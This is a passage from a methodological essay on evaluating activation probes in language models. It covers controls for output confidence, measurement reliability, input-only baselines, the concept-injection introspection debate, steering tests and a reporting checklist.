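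For GPT-2, Carmichael's probe had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the model's loss on the next token. The correlation fell to 0.29 after Carmichael controlled for the probability of the most likely token and the length of the activation vector, and adding entropy as a control lowered it to 0.21. Across 14 models, the first two controls removed 60% of the correlation on average. Some probes retained almost no correlation. For Llama 3.2 3B, the partial correlation was 0.09, below the 0.15 that Carmichael treats as the limit of detection, and it was about zero with a nonlinear control for confidence. For Qwen 2.5 3B, the partial correlation was 0.26.

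Carmichael also added a stronger control to the GPT-2 test by training a small network to predict the loss from the last layer's activations. With this control, the partial correlation fell by about half, to 0.14. The control is useful because the last layer determines every token probability, including those that summaries such as entropy don't capture.

If knowledge makes a model both confident and correct, a probe that reads knowledge will be correlated with confidence, and regressing out confidence will remove some of the real signal. Carmichael may therefore go too far in describing the part that the controls remove as output confidence in disguise. A large drop in the probe's performance shows that much of its success was available from the output, but not whether the probe reads knowledge or confidence.

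If a probe still predicts its label after controlling for output confidence, that is not safe evidence that it reads more than confidence. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) simulated 120 summer days on which hot weather increased both ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Sales and deaths had a correlation of 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced it to −0.02. When people's ratings of the heat were used instead, the correlation was still 0.33 and highly significant. The ratings had a reliability of 0.40, meaning only 40% of their variance reflected the temperature, so controlling for them removed only part of its effect. In 10,000 simulations of this kind, the false link was significant 92% of the time.

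The size of the leftover is easy to work out in a simple case. Suppose the probe's score and the label each have a correlation of ρ with the model's true confidence and are otherwise unrelated. If the researcher's measure of confidence has reliability α, the partial correlation is

ρ²(1 − α) / (1 − αρ²)

With ρ = 0.7, this is 0.37 for a reliability of 0.4 and 0.16 for a reliability of 0.8. It is zero only for a perfect measure. In a sample of 1,000 questions, 0.16 is about five standard errors from zero, so a probe that contains only confidence would appear to contain something more.

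More data make the mistake more likely, because even a small leftover becomes statistically significant in a large sample. Westfall and Yarkoni calculated how often a test meant to have a 5% error rate would find a false effect. With a reliability of 0.8, which psychologists usually accept, the rate was 9% for 300 people and correlations of 0.4. It rose to 25% for 30,000 people, even though the correlations were only 0.2.

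A token probability is a noisy measure of the model's confidence in an answer. The researcher can compute it exactly, but only for one string, and in the "Canberra" example that string's probability was far from the model's confidence. Agreement across samples and verbalized confidence are imperfect measures too. Adding up the probabilities of different wordings and using several measures together will raise the reliability. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which include the measurement error in the analysis. If the reliability is unknown, a researcher can calculate how low it would have to be to explain the whole leftover.

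### Use the input alone, or labels without meaning

A probe may also succeed by detecting features of the question itself. Hard questions tend to produce both low confidence and wrong answers, and their wording can reveal the difficulty before the model processes them. To check for this, researchers can train a simple classifier on features of the input, such as the names in the question, its length, or its token embeddings. If this classifier does as well as the probe, the probe's accuracy is not evidence that the model computed the property. The classifier has to be simple because a powerful enough one could in principle compute the model's activations from the input, just as the model does.

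John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 for probes that predict grammatical properties such as parts of speech. They gave each word an arbitrary label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. A probe that learns the arbitrary labels nearly as well as the real ones has succeeded largely by memorising. As Carmichael points out, a probe can pass this test and still read only the model's confidence, so a control task can't replace an output-only baseline.

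*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) applied both ideas to claims that models can monitor their own activations. Ji-An and colleagues had made one such claim after training a probe to detect wrongdoing in sentences such as "I told my baby I hated her when she cried". They divided the probe's scores into two groups, showed a model sentences with their group labels, and had it predict the label of a new sentence. The model did this well, and they concluded that it could monitor the activations behind the labels.

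But the labels largely follow what the sentence describes, so the model could have learned to recognise wrongdoing from the sentence itself. Singh and colleagues shuffled the wrongdoing labels before training the probe, so that it still defined a direction in the activations, but one unrelated to wrongdoing. The accuracy of two Llama models then fell close to what they would get by always giving the more common label. In another version, the labels came from the direction along which the activations varied most. A linear classifier that used only the input vectors predicted these labels about as well as the model did, from similar numbers of examples.

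One weakness of the shuffled control is that an arbitrary direction may be hard to infer from a few hundred examples, even with full access to the activations. A classifier trained on the activations with the same examples would show how well a system with that access could do.

Singh and colleagues also re-examined a study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, in which a prompt contradicts a fact that the model has learned, for example with the claim that Rome is the capital of France. The labels had three levels for how strongly each answer dominated the activations, and the model had to predict the level. The classifier used only the input vectors for "France" and "Rome", which did not indicate that there was a conflict.

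| Model and label | Model's own prediction | Input-only classifier | Always the most common level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, learned answer | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3 70B, contradicting answer | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 3 27B, learned answer | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B, contradicting answer | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.57 |

The classifier matched or beat the model in every row, but the comparison isn't fair because the classifier had 450 training examples and the model had 30 in its prompt. The result still shows that the names alone predict the labels, which is enough to undermine the claim of self-monitoring.

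### The dispute over concept injection

An input-only classifier can't explain Lindsey's injection results, because the text is the same whether or not the researcher adds a vector. Singh and colleagues accept this, but object that the model may detect something unusual without identifying its activations as the cause.

To test this, they added trials in which the prompt itself pushed the model towards a concept, with lines such as "You are obsessed with" followed by the concept. When the only possible answers were "injected" and "not injected", Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 27B reproduced Lindsey's pattern of some detections and few false alarms, but they also often called the manipulated prompts injections. The researchers then gave the models three options: an injected thought, a manipulated prompt, or neither. Llama was near chance and chose "injected" most of the time. Gemma mostly chose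 "neither", as did Qwen 2.5 72B, which had hardly reported any injections before. None of the three could reliably tell an injection from a manipulated prompt.

Singh and colleagues add that success would not have been enough to show introspection. A model uses its own activations to classify the sentiment of a review, but nobody calls that introspection. They reserve the term for a second-order process, in which one of the model's computations is about another. In their view, showing this requires evidence from inside the model, such as an intervention that disrupts the model's reports but not the behaviour they describe.

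Defenders of Lindsey's conclusion can reply that Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude models Lindsey used, and that weaker models may fail where those models would succeed. They can also point out that the wording of the prompt mattered, since Gemma reproduced the original pattern with only one of two versions. Finally, they can argue that it is understandable for a model to call a manipulated prompt an injection when the only other available answer is that nothing happened.

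The layer at which the vector is injected also matters. Singh and colleagues reported the settings at which each model was most often correct, and for Llama this was layer 2 of 80. A vector added that early acts much like a change to the input, so a model might well confuse the two. Singh and colleagues concede in a footnote that some prompts will probably always produce activations similar to those from an injection. Even perfect access to those activations would not reveal whether a prompt or an injection caused them.

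Macar and colleagues offer some of the internal evidence that Singh and colleagues want. They found a distributed circuit in Gemma 3 27B that detects anomalies, and adding a learned vector increased reports of injection by about 75% for concepts not used to find the vector. The model may therefore detect more than it normally reports. But Singh and colleagues propose an anomaly detector as the simpler explanation, so the finding fits both accounts.

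The three-way test weakens the case for introspection in the open models, but the question remains unsettled for Claude. A better design would include an ordinary input and a separate injection in the same trial. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) shows a vision-language model an image and asks it to name the main object, say whether a thought was injected, and name that thought. A second version of the prompt puts the injection questions first. If the model names the injected concept as the object in the image, it has confused the two sources.

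### Change the activations

Steering tests whether the probe's direction affects the model's output, whereas the earlier checks cover only what the probe can predict. If adding the direction to the model's activations changes the output more than adding a random direction of the same length, the direction has some causal effect. If it doesn't, the probe may be reading something the model doesn't use, or the researcher may have chosen the wrong layer or strength.

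A change in the output doesn't identify the property, because a confidence direction would also produce one. In the notation used for late probes, adding c × (uₜ − uₛ) to the final vector z raises the log-odds of token t over token s by

c × ‖uₜ − uₛ‖²

This holds for any question, even one the model can't answer correctly. A direction that contains only the readout for "True" and "False" would therefore easily pass the steering test.

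Singh and colleagues make a similar point about the study of conflicting answers. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues injected a vector for the contradicting answer, such as "Rome", and the model then predicted a higher level for that answer and a lower one for the answer it had learned. They took this as evidence of self-monitoring. But if the model inferred the levels from the two names, a vector that strengthens one name would change its prediction in the same way.

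The researcher needs an outcome on which the explanations differ. If a direction helps a model use what it knows, adding it should correct some errors on facts the model knows and do little for facts it doesn't know. Simhi and colleagues used steering in this way to check their labels. If the direction only raises confidence, adding it should make the model surer of its right and wrong answers alike and hardly change its accuracy. The researcher should write down these predictions before running the test, and repeat the test after removing any component that the direction shares with a confidence direction.

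Interventions can also provide a measurement for each example. In the arithmetic study, the researchers replaced the activations of the units used for problems written in digits and recorded how much each answer depended on them. The model was more likely to solve a problem when its answer depended more on these units, which confirmed that the circuit-loading scores were not an artefact of the approximation used to compute them. This result links success to a particular part of the network, whereas a shift in the output under steering does not. The comparison with entropy is still needed, because that part may contribute to both correctness and confidence.

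### What a paper should report

1. The source of the labels, the estimated share that are wrong, and every rule used to discard examples.
2. The layer and token position that the probe reads, how the researchers chose them, and scores for both frozen and refitted probes if conditions change.
3. Every output feature in the baseline and the prompt used to obtain it. The baseline should have the same training examples and labels as the probe.
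4. The training loss and stopping rule for both predictors, as Liang and colleagues recommend. If the comparison uses log loss, so should the stopping rule.
5. The gain over the baseline with an interval, how often the same procedure finds a gain in labels drawn from confidence alone, and the smallest planted signal that it can detect.
6. The number of confident errors, with the probe's precision and recall on them beside those of random and lowest-confidence flagging. A high AUROC based on 12 errors means little.
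7. The partial correlation, together with an estimate of how reliable the confidence measure is.
8. The score of an input-only classifier trained on as many examples as the probe.
9. The effect of steering on accuracy and on confidence separately, with random directions of equal length for comparison.
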